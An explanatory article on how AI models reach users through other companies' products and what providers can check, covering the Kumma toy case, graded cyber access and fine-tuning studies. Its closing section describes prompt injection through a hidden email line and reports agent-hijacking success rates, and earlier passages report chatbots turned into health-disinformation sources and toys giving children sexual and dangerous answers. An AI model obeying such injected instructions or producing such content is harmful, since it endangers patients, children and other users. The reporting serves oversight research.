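# Safety oversight of AI models built into other companies' products

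## How AI models reach people inside other products

Safety oversight of embedded AI models consists of the checks, duties and controls that apply when one company's AI model works inside another company's product. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text, often with images and sound, and respond to requests with answers, code or a series of actions in other software. A few companies build the most capable models, and far more companies put them into things people already use, such as medical records, office software, customer service lines and talking toys.

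A model provider develops a model and offers it to others. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A cloud host runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. A reseller also sells access but may not run the model itself. An integrator builds the model into its own product or service. The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that puts the finished product to use, and the end user is the person who works with it.

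BSA, a software industry group, gives two everyday examples of integration in its post *Unpacking the AI Stack*: a video-meeting assistant that summarises the meeting, and a retailer's chatbot that explains the refund policy. One company can hold several positions in the chain. A retailer that builds such a chatbot for its own shop, for example, is both integrator and deployer. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) divide the roles differently in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They separate integrators from "model adapters", who retrain or modify a model for a particular field, and warn that the lines between such roles are often blurry in practice.

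### The routes

The most direct route is an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to a model that another company runs. The model stays under the provider's control throughout. The integrator opens an account with the provider, receives a secret key that identifies the account, and typically pays by the amount of text processed.

A cloud marketplace offers the same kind of channel through a middleman. Developers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own API or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the investor research site Sacra. An integrator that already rents computers from Amazon may find it easier to add a model to that bill than to sign up with a new supplier. 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, citing a draft prospectus obtained by Reuters, that Amazon and Google collect payment from Claude's customers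 on their platforms, keep roughly 16 cents of each dollar, and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

A plugin is an add-on that connects a model to outside data or lets it act in other software. The product may still be the provider's own chat assistant, but the assistant now also works with systems that belong to someone else, such as a calendar, a customer database, or a payment system.

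Vendors add bundled assistants by updating office or enterprise software that an organisation already owns. The customer then becomes the deployer of a model it never selected. The consultancy Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that "Claude may show up in the platforms you already use", whether or not the customer chose it.

Models also reach products through fine-tuning and published weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as several thousand hospital discharge letters, so that it writes in the style of that material. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can do this without knowing how the original model was built, and that the original builder need not know what the fine-tuning is for. Some providers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and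 that define the model. Anyone with suitable computers can download the weights and run the model privately, without having to send requests through the provider.

A single product can combine these routes. It might use downloaded weights to turn speech into text, call an API to summarise the text, and reach the customer as a feature of a larger software suite.

Public statistics do not show what share of AI use happens inside other companies' products, so this paragraph relies on sales figures. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Sales billed by usage, which is how companies normally pay for an API, made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the same half, Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. OpenAI has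 a far larger consumer audience, but its finance chief said in November that business customers now supply about half of its revenue (孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, also describes growing API sales). All three numbers are loose proxies, because they include both a bank that buys a model for its own programmers and a software company that resells a model's answers to thousands of clinics. The upward trend is clearer than the current share, and growth may speed up. The same finance chief said that a contract with Microsoft had limited OpenAI's sales through other clouds, and 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, quotes her as expecting that channel to provide a powerful push in 2027.

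### One request, from the doctor to the model and back

A company might sell hospitals a tool that summarises doctors' notes using another company's model, which the tool reaches through a cloud host. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a similar case, in which the developer of a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer bought a voice recognition model from a second company so that doctors could dictate comments into the report. In this example, the British medicines regulator assesses the tool, and other regulators can ask to see data sheets for the models inside it.

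A doctor finishes a consultation, dictates a note and presses a button. The tool sends the note, perhaps with earlier letters from the patient's record, to the servers of the integrator, the company that built the AI model into the tool. The integrator's software adds standing instructions that the doctor never sees, such as instructions to keep the output under 150 words, list medicines separately and not suggest a diagnosis. It may also remove the patient's name. It attaches the integrator's account key, which identifies only the integrator, so the companies further up the supply chain usually can't tell which doctor made the request. Some integrators also send a coded user number, which lets those companies link requests from the same person without learning who that person is.

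The cloud host checks the key, adds the request to the integrator's bill and sends the text to the machines that run the model. Those machines need the text in readable form. The contract and settings determine whether anyone keeps a copy afterwards or lets an automatic filter or a member of staff look at it. The model writes a summary or declines to, and the result returns by the same route. Ideally, the doctor corrects the summary before filing it.

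| | Sees the text | Knows the doctor | Can change the model's behaviour | Can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor (end user) | The note and the summary, but not the hidden instructions | – | Only through the wording of the note or request | Can stop using the tool |
| Hospital (deployer) | Yes, in its own records | By name and role | Through whatever settings the tool offers | For one doctor or for the whole hospital |
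| Integrator | Usually all of it, including the instructions | Often, through the tool's login | Through instructions, filters, fine-tuning or a switch to another model | For a doctor or a hospital |
| Cloud host | The text crosses its machines; the contract limits who may look | Knows the integrator | Through filters and the choice of versions on sale | For the integrator, and so for every hospital behind it |
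| Model provider | On its own API, as for the cloud host; behind another company's cloud, possibly nothing | Knows the integrator at most | Through retraining, new versions and trained refusals | For the integrator on its own API; through a cloud, by agreement with the host or by withdrawing the model |

The organisations in this table that know the most about the people involved have the least control over the model. The hospital can name the doctor and look up the patient, but it cannot retrain the model. The provider can, but it may be unable to tell a cardiologist from someone using a stolen password. It also lacks a precise way to stop a bad user, since closing the integrator's account takes the tool away from hospitals that did nothing wrong. Brown similarly points out that the companies that deal directly with customers, often small ones, may lack the power, access or capability to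 address every risk that reaches those customers.

The table would look different for the other routes. If the integrator had downloaded the weights and run the model on its own machines, the last two rows would be nearly empty, because nearly every power in them would pass to the integrator. If the hospital had bought the summariser as part of a large records suite, the suite's vendor might add another layer with its own instructions and logs.

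### The discrete deployment

Much of AI safety practice developed around discrete deployments, a simpler arrangement in which a company finishes one model, evaluates it once, publishes one safety report (often called a "system card") and releases the model on one date. Legislators have taken a similar approach. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could reasonably cause or materially enable critical harm.

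The arrangement was always a simplification, because providers also revise their own chat assistants after launch, but it still describes a provider's own chat site fairly well. The provider has an account for each subscriber and can study what people ask. It decides which version answers them and can replace that version overnight. Embedding a model in another company's product weakens each of these advantages, and how much depends on the route by which the model reaches users.

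According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Anthropic's prospectus counts 11,900 businesses that each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. A company can vet 11,900 customers, but it has no comparable way to vet the people who use those customers' products, and nobody publishes how many of them there are. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's usage study for February 2026 drew on a million conversations from its chat site and its own API. The study therefore leaves out requests through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms, though this does not prove that Anthropic knows nothing about that traffic.

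How a model will be used is even harder to predict. Wang and colleagues argue that testing a general-purpose model on its own falls into a "framing trap" because it leaves out the people, rules and working habits around the finished system, which shape the harm. Fine-tuning and instructions can make one model behave quite differently on what looks like the same task. A provider might report that its model summarises medical text accurately, but that result would be weak evidence about a summariser told to stay under 150 words and read by a tired doctor at the end of a night shift. The argument is strong for harms of that sort but weaker for abilities the model has wherever it runs, such as skill at breaking into computers, which a test of the model alone can detect.

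Tracking model versions is mostly a record-keeping problem. An integrator may keep an older version because a new one would disrupt instructions that took months to get right. It may send easy notes to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model, or change suppliers from one month to the next. The name on the doctor's screen stays the same in each case. If the provider publishes a warning about one version, the hospital may have no quick way to find out whether its own tool is affected.

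Providers take longer to withdraw a faulty model when other people's work depends on it. A chat site can swap one model for another and only mildly annoy its users. A hospital that tested a summariser built on one model has reason to test it again with the replacement, and until then its doctors either write summaries by hand or keep using the faulty version. The provider also notifies the integrator of the fault first, and the integrator has to pass the notice on. Withdrawal is hardest when people have downloaded the weights, because the provider can take down the official copy but cannot reach the copies on other people's machines.

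### Ordinary product harms and misuse of frontier capabilities

The harms that can follow are of two sorts, and measures that work for one may do little for the other.

A summary that omits a penicillin allergy is an ordinary, unintended product harm. The doctor and the hospital are best placed to notice the omission because they can compare the summary with the original note. The integrator can often fix the problem with better instructions or a check that every medicine in the note appears in the summary. Testing under working conditions, clear warnings, correction of the fault and compensation for the patient are familiar remedies that suit this kind of harm reasonably well. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that well-meaning users can cause accidental harm in high-risk settings when they know too little about the model, so much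 of the remedy is passing information down the supply chain.

A different kind of misuse draws on a frontier capability, an ability found only in the most advanced models of the day, such as finding unknown software flaws. For example, the person with the stolen hospital password might paste a bank's program code into the notes field and ask for a way to break in. If the integrator's instructions fail to keep the model to its task, the summariser gives that person access to everything the model can do. The hospital audits summaries for medical accuracy and is not looking for this. The victims are outside the chain and have no contract with anyone in it. Compensation may come too late to matter, and the sum could be far more than a small integrator can pay.

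The main defence against this second sort of harm is safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks, that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The model provider builds many of them, but companies further down the supply chain can undo them. Williams and colleagues explain that a company that modifies someone else's model can raise the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safety features. A company can do either without bad intent. For example, an integrator that improves a coding assistant for honest customers may also make it more useful to criminals.

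The difference affects where oversight has to act. For the missing allergy, the hospital and the integrator know most of what matters, and a rule about medical summarisers could cover them without addressing how the model was trained. For the break-in, waiting for harm to appear in a particular product is a poor plan. Even Wang and colleagues, who generally prefer rules on uses and consequences, accept rules on the model itself in narrow circumstances where the danger is severe and a remedy after the event may be inadequate. Some requests don't fit clearly into either case. A hospital's security contractor and a criminal can both use the same words to ask a model to find a flaw in the same code, and a provider that sees only the integrator's key has little information to tell them apart.

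## What model providers can check and stop

A provider that sees only an integrator's account key can still learn something about the business behind it, starting with the form a new integrator fills in. As a last step, the provider can stop serving the business by closing its account.

### From sign-up to suspension

Opening an API account usually takes an email address and a payment card. A provider can ask for more, such as a company registration, a description of the planned product, the age of its users or an identity document. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government ID before giving them access to certain advanced models. The answers give the provider a rough idea of the product and someone to hold responsible. But integrators supply these answers themselves, often before the product exists. The company behind the hospital summariser could answer truthfully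 in March and add a chatbot for patients in June, and a dishonest applicant could lie. The questions are still useful because if an integrator says it is making a toy for five-year-olds, the provider knows to check that account more closely, and if the integrator hides this, the provider has a clear reason to close the account later.

The integrator also accepts a usage policy, which lists forbidden and restricted uses. The provider has no contract with the hospital or the doctor, so it relies on flow-down terms, which are clauses that a buyer must impose on its own customers. If the provider forbids using the model to write malicious software, the integrator copies the ban into its contract with the hospital, and the hospital copies it into its rules for staff. These terms give the provider a right to act but no new information. The provider usually can't tell whether the integrator passed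 the ban on, and even if it did, the ban may be one line in an IT policy that staff haven't read.

Once requests start to arrive, the provider can run classifiers on them, which is the first control that deals with what people actually do with the model. A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that reads requests or answers and scores them for signs of trouble, such as sexual content involving children or an attempt to break into a computer. The provider may block the answer if the score is above a certain level, or may only record a flag for staff to review if the score is lower.

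A classifier has little information beyond the text. A pharmacist checking a lethal dose and a person planning suicide may type the same words, and someone with a harmful project can split it into steps that each look harmless. The integrator's standing instructions can help because they are sent with every request. If they tell the model that it is a teddy bear talking to a small child, the provider should treat everything that follows differently.

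Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when real abuse is rare. Suppose an integrator's customers send ten million requests a month, and 100 of those come from people seeking to do serious harm. A classifier that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be a real case. The provider can't sensibly block every flagged request or have staff read them all, so it has reason to look for accounts that are flagged repeatedly. That works when one person is behind an account, but much less well when an integrator sends the requests of 40,000 doctors through a single account.

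Coded numbers for individual end users partly solve this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both have an API field for such a number and advise integrators to scramble the user's name or email address before sending it. If most of the flags on the summariser's account come from one number, the provider can ask the integrator to investigate that user, or block that number without cutting off the other doctors. This depends on the integrator, which can leave the field empty or send the same number for everybody. Several nurses may also share a login, and a blocked user may be able to register again.

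Suspending an integrator's account is the provider's strongest control and in one respect the simplest, since the account's key stops working and so does every feature that depends on it. The provider needs enough evidence to justify the damage to honest customers, which may make it slow to act against a large integrator. Suspension doesn't remove the product from sale or prevent the integrator from signing up again under another name or switching to another provider.

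### What the provider cannot see

All of these controls except sign-up and the usage policy require the provider to see the traffic, but ordinary commercial arrangements can hide much of it.

Many customers want the provider to keep no copy of their text. A hospital, for example, has duties of confidentiality, and text that the provider doesn't store can't be stolen from it. Under a no-retention agreement, the provider can still run a classifier as the text passes through, but it can't review the text later. If a patient complains about an answer a month afterward, the provider has no record to check. The provider will also find it harder to spot patterns that build up over weeks when no single request is worth blocking.

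A cloud host can put the provider further away still. When the host runs the model and looks for abuse itself, the provider depends on the host's filters, the host's judgement and whatever the host chooses to report. The documentation that three companies published in 2025 shows the differences:

| | Ordinary text | Exceptions | Who looks for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Kept for up to 30 days to monitor abuse | Approved customers could have their text left out of the logs | OpenAI |
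| Anthropic's API | Deleted within 30 days | Up to two years for text flagged as breaking the usage policy; under a no-retention agreement, Anthropic still kept classifier results | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock (cloud host) | Not stored by the service | – | Amazon, by automated checks without human readers; model providers had no access to customers' text |

Moving the same summariser from Anthropic's API to Amazon's cloud therefore changes who can investigate it, though the doctor using it notices no difference. The move can help oversight because Amazon may know the customer better than Anthropic does, from years of billing and other services, and can cut off the customer's cloud servers as well as the model. But if someone spreads suspicious requests across two clouds and a direct account, each company sees only part of the pattern.

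Resellers also make misuse harder to detect. A reseller that pools its customers sends all their requests through one account, so the provider sees a mixture of school projects, customer service and possibly crime, and one customer's bad requests are a small share of the total. The provider depends on the reseller to check its customers at sign-up and send a separate user ID for each one. Otherwise, these customers go unchecked and the provider can't single any of them out.

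People who want a lot of access without scrutiny can also open many accounts under false names, or buy access from resellers who have done so. Each account's use then stays too low to attract attention. Providers can search for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or near-identical requests at similar times. But closing the accounts they find this way achieves little if the people behind them can open replacements faster.

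### The Kumma bear

The best-documented test of these controls involves Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy built on an OpenAI model and sold for $99. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that reports on dangerous toys every year, published tests of children's toys with chatbots inside. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* lists four of the toys, including Kumma.

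Walker reports in *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills* that problems appeared almost as soon as testing began. Landymore writes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a fire, suggested where to find pills, and talked at length about sexual fetishes, including role-play between a teacher and a student. The testers had raised the first sexual topic themselves. In the passage of PIRG's report that AFP quoted, they said they were surprised by how readily the bear took it up, made it more graphic and added new topics.

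OpenAI acted quickly once the findings were public. On 14 November, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). OpenAI told Fox Business that its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors applies to every developer on its API, and that it monitors and enforces the ban. However, the evidence in this case came from a few researchers with a shop-bought bear. OpenAI did not mention any earlier warning from its own systems in its statement. Even if classifiers had flagged the bear's conversations, the flags would have been of little use unless someone acted on them.

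FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit. But when AFP checked the company's website, the bear was still on sale at the same price, now listed as running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. So the suspension had cut FoloToy off from one supplier but had not taken the bear off the market. R.J. Cross of PIRG, who co-wrote the report, welcomed the action in a comment to CNN but called it "far from a systemic fix".

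By March 2026 FoloToy was claiming to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, while OpenAI said the company's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have advertised a model it didn't have, opened a new account under a different name, or used a model whose weights OpenAI had published. OpenAI did not clarify which. The first would be false advertising, the second would mean OpenAI's suspension had failed, and the third would mean no suspension could stop the bear from using the model. A parent looking at the website could not tell which was true.

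PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its next report, in November 2026, and FoloToy's bear, Kumma, did much better. It now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The result alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a different model and how much from FoloToy's audit or new filters. Two other toys failed. The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives around the house. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a tester who asks only a few questions could easily pass a toy that fails after half an hour.

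Much of the later pressure fell on toymakers and shops. US senators asked six toy companies, including FoloToy, about their safeguards, and Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a campaign urging the companies to publish their replies. In January 2026, the children's media group Common Sense Media tested three AI toys with accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and rated the toys' overall risk "Unacceptable" (*AI Toys*, 2026). In March, a U.S. Senate letter (2026) urged the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to use its full authority against unfair or deceptive practices.

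The shops had more immediate power. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that all three were investigating a plush bunny that had given sexualised answers. Mortimer also found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. On 23 November more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales until independent tests showed the toys to be safe. Ten days later Amazon was withdrawing many AI toys and introducing stricter checks for new ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026), which compares the screening to what Amazon might usually apply to fire extinguishers and life jackets. A retailer can remove a toy whichever model is inside it, so changing supplier doesn't help the toymaker, but the retailer can't stop the toymaker from selling through its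 own website.

### How easily a toymaker can sign up

After the Kumma tests, Cross and Rory Erlich, a colleague at PIRG, looked at how toymakers get access to AI models. They published the results on 2 March 2026 as *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. PIRG applied for developer access from five providers and noted what each asked. It then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. The table combines Landymore's account of the test with the age rules that he and NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* describe.

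| Provider | Questions at sign-up | Rules on children |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Basic details such as an email address and card number | No chatbot users under 13; toymakers may build on its models and must keep minors safe |
| Google | The same | Developers may not use its models in products meant for minors |
| Meta | The same | No chatbot users under 13 |
| xAI | The same | No chatbot users under 13 |
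| Anthropic | Also the intended use, and whether the product was for minors | Chatbot users must be 18; children may use versions modified with safeguards |

Providers' written rules differ more than their checks do. The same teddy bear could breach Google's terms but comply with OpenAI's if the toymaker takes responsibility for safety, and with Anthropic's if it has suitable safeguards. Google's rule is the strictest for integrators, yet Google asked PIRG nothing that would have revealed a breach. PIRG also found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models. Some of those claims may be false, as FoloToy's may have been, but a provider with such a rule could still easily search toy listings for its own name.

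OpenAI replied that it has strict policies for all developers, takes action against those it catches breaking them, and runs classifiers to help prevent its services from harming minors. This reasonably answers part of the criticism, because PIRG measured how hard it is for developers to get access, and OpenAI was in effect pointing to the controls that apply afterward. A 15-minute simulation can't show what would happen to a toy with 10,000 young users after three months of traffic. Kumma is better evidence on that question, and the later controls did not keep it out of shops.

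Cross finds it contradictory that companies without a child-safe chatbot let anyone with a credit card build one for children. PIRG noted in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* that OpenAI warns ChatGPT may produce output unsuitable for some ages. In *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (Park, 2026), PIRG's president makes a similar case and objects to AI companies outsourcing child safety to little-known firms. The providers' position has some logic, since a toymaker controls the microphone, the instructions and the age of the intended customer, and a good toymaker can make an adult model much safer for children. The position is weakest when the provider has not checked whether the toymaker is a good one. Cross wants providers, at a minimum, to keep a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children. This would not stop people from lying,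 but the provider would at least know which accounts to test, and Anthropic's form suggests that asking is practical.

### Safeguards that may stop at the provider's own chatbot

Answers about elections show why an honest integrator should check whether it gets the same protections as people who use the provider's own chatbot, rather than assume that it does.

Safeguards have differed between chatbots and developer interfaces since at least 2024. That year, journalists tested several models' election answers through developer interfaces, and some of the companies told them this explained the missing safeguards. Anthropic said its election measures would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API version later, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Representatives of Meta and Google also expected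 their consumer chatbots to best reflect their work on voter information.

For the 2026 midterms, Anthropic tested two models with more than 600 questions about candidates, voting procedures and dates. The models searched the web for such questions 92% and 95% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*. Searching makes a current answer more likely but doesn't guarantee a correct one. Anthropic also planned banners linked to information from Democracy Works, a voting information group, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Both measures may be missing from another company's product. An integrator using the API has to turn on web search and pay for it, and a banner on Claude's own site doesn't automatically appear on the site of a newspaper whose assistant uses Claude.

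The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good then commissioned a much larger test of seven AI services. The test used common questions from Google's search suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models, so the gap between it and ChatGPT may partly reflect what Microsoft built around them, but the test did not isolate that effect.

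NPR reported in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The testers answered that they had obtained comparable results on the web interface. If they are right, inactive safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors, and the problem lies in the model or in the safeguards themselves. If Anthropic is right, the figures overstate the errors of its own chatbot but still matter to companies that build Claude into their products. A city council that builds a voter helpline on Claude uses the developer interface, so its callers have only the protection available there.

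A provider could reduce this problem by publishing a list of which safeguards are in the model, which run automatically on the API and which exist only on its own site. Trained refusals are part of the model, so they remain in every product that uses it unless someone modifies the model. An integrator can rebuild most of the other safeguards, but only if it knows they are missing.

### Graded access

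For frontier capabilities, a provider can use graded access, which gives vetted customers a dangerous capability and other customers a restricted version. The restricted version may be the same model with stricter refusals and filters, or a weaker model. Refusing all help with hacking would also deny it to the people who repair software, so vetting considers the person or company making a request instead of the request's text.

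OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a security team. OpenAI could send risky-looking requests from other users to a less capable model. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests, for participants who had passed more thorough checks.

Anthropic began with a short list of institutions it chose, whereas OpenAI built a programme that many individuals could apply to. In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but kept it off general sale. The organisations, which got access through Project Glasswing, were to find and repair flaws in important software, much of it their own. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7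 to the public, with automatic blocks on high-risk security requests, and invited security professionals to apply for permission to do legitimate work that the blocks would stop. Both companies have released newer models since, and the conditions for access can change with each release.

This arrangement suits embedded models in one respect. A tool that summarises doctors' notes doesn't need to find software flaws, so its integrator loses nothing by accepting the restricted version. The person with the stolen hospital password then reaches a model that refuses or can help less, even if the integrator's instructions fail. The provider doesn't need to know anything about the doctor for this protection to work.

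Oversight is harder when the integrator sells security software and has a good reason to want the full capability. The provider can vet the integrator thoroughly, but the integrator's customers will write the requests. Unless a flow-down term requires the integrator to vet those customers too, and somebody checks that it does, unvetted customers can use the integrator's approved account to get around the programme. The integrator can reduce this risk by letting its product scan only systems that the customer has proved it owns, since ownership is easier to verify than intent. Stolen logins remain a danger at every level.

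Graded access also gives the provider a lot of discretion. A small hospital's only IT worker may need help with a security flaw as badly as a large bank does, but have far less paperwork to prove it. Strict entry rules keep out some of these defenders along with the criminals, but if the rules are loose, verification soon proves very little. The provider does not always decide alone, as the US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models showed.

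## How integration changes a model's abilities and safeguards

The hospital summariser that doctors use combines the provider's model with the integrator's instructions, a patient's old letters, a connection to the records system and perhaps some extra training. The provider has probably never tested that combination.

Some of these changes make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues describe a 2023 analysis by Davidson and colleagues of cheap ways to improve a model after training, such as teaching it to use a search engine or having it choose the best of several draft answers. Most of the improvements raised benchmark scores more than using five times the training computation would have, and many raised them more than using twenty times would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A provider that tests only the bare model can therefore underestimate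 what a finished product can do.

| Change | Can it raise capability? | Can it weaken safeguards? | Can it expose the product to hostile input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Somewhat, by drawing out skills the model already has | Yes | Rarely |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, mainly in the chosen field | Yes, even with harmless examples | If outsiders can influence the examples |
| Added data | Yes, by supplying facts the model lacked | Yes, even with harmless documents | If outsiders can write or edit the documents |
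| Tools and plugins | Yes, because the model can now act | Yes, if refusals learned in conversation don't carry over to actions | Yes |
| Several models combined | Yes, if each does what it is best at | Yes, if one carries out a step another would refuse | Yes, because one misled model can mislead the rest |
| New model version | Usually | Sometimes | If the new version is easier to mislead |

### Instructions and fine-tuning

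Instructions are the easiest change to make, and they can override much of a model's safety training. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion Into Health Disinformation Chatbots*. They accessed five models through developer interfaces, gave each hidden instructions to answer health questions falsely, and asked each the same ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. Four of the models complied every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of its 20 answers. Newer models have replaced all five, so the rates are weak evidence about products on sale now. Still, the difference between models suggests that an integrator that changes supplier but keeps its instructions may get quite different refusals.

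Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Williams and colleagues recount that Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training models on harmless, widely used datasets. The effect appeared both in models with published weights and in models available only through an API. One plausible reason is that such datasets mostly train a model to do what it is asked and contain few examples of declining.

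Later studies mostly found the same effect, but its size varies widely. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared general models with medically fine-tuned versions of them on ten categories of high-risk medical questions, using two scores for unsafe answers (higher is worse). Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 1.6 and 1.5. A medical version called UltraMedical scored 61.2 and 47.5, while a different medical version scored only 4.8 and 4.0. Both versions had medical training, so the subject matter alone can't explain the difference.

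Fine-tuning on non-medical examples can also make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although openly harmful examples did more damage. A training method designed to protect refusals prevented much of the loss and kept the mathematics scores competitive. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a three-turn conversational test of medical ethics in Japanese, medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of the Chinese model Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50. The drop was larger for a version about four times the size.

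*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning, and several model families got worse. UltraMedical models consistently improved, however, even though the same family did badly on the high-risk medical questions in the other study. The two studies tested different things, and a model could plausibly become more careful about controlling a robot while becoming more likely to give dangerous advice.

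The choice of test may also explain part of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and with the evaluator that marks the answers. Some fine-tuned models replied to safety questions with incoherent text, which automated evaluators could not judge reliably. An earlier project for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), recommends repeating the fine-tuning as well as the test, because a single run may mislead. This is expensive for a small integrator, but the evidence gives it little reason to rely on somebody else's result, even for the same base model and field.

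### Added data

Many products search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request, then send both to the model. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the summariser use a patient's earlier letters without retraining and usually makes answers more accurate.

Integration can also make a model less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) tested models on harmful questions with and without passages from Wikipedia. With the passages, Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Even safe documents, meaning those with no harmful answer to the question, had this effect. The model was far more likely to answer unsafely with a safe document than with no document. Safe documents were also the source of 81.8% of its unsafe answers, but this is weaker evidence because they made up nearly 95% of the documents retrieved.

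*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found a similar decline across tests of refusal, bias and harmfulness, and telling the model to be safe did not prevent it. The controlled experiments, which covered only short exchanges in English, suggested that the main cause was the presence of added text, more than its quantity or accuracy. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) separates the possible causes by changing one condition at a time: no documents, random documents, documents on the right topic, and documents containing the exact answer. It also discusses the possibility that a harmless passage can prompt a model to recall unsafe material from its training. If that is right, screening the patient's letters for dangerous content would not restore the summariser's refusals. The doctor would rarely notice the missing refusals, since few doctors ask harmful questions, but the person with the stolen password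 might.

### Tools, several models and new versions

Tools increase the harm a model's mistakes can do because the model can act as well as write text. Suppose a patient emails the hospital a letter with a hidden line telling the AI to forward the whole record to an outside address. A model can mistake that line for an instruction from its user, a weakness known as prompt injection. A summariser that can send email might then leak the record, whereas one without tools might produce an odd summary.

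In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute tested how easily an AI agent can be hijacked, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The agent handled email, travel bookings, messages and bank payments in simulated workplaces, where some of the data it read contained hostile instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After specialists wrote new attacks for that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time. An integrator that had run only the published test would have been far too confident in the agent's safety. Newer models resist these attacks much better. Anthropic said in November 2025 that attackers who adapted their attempts succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, but that rate is still high for a product that reads thousands of outside documents a day.

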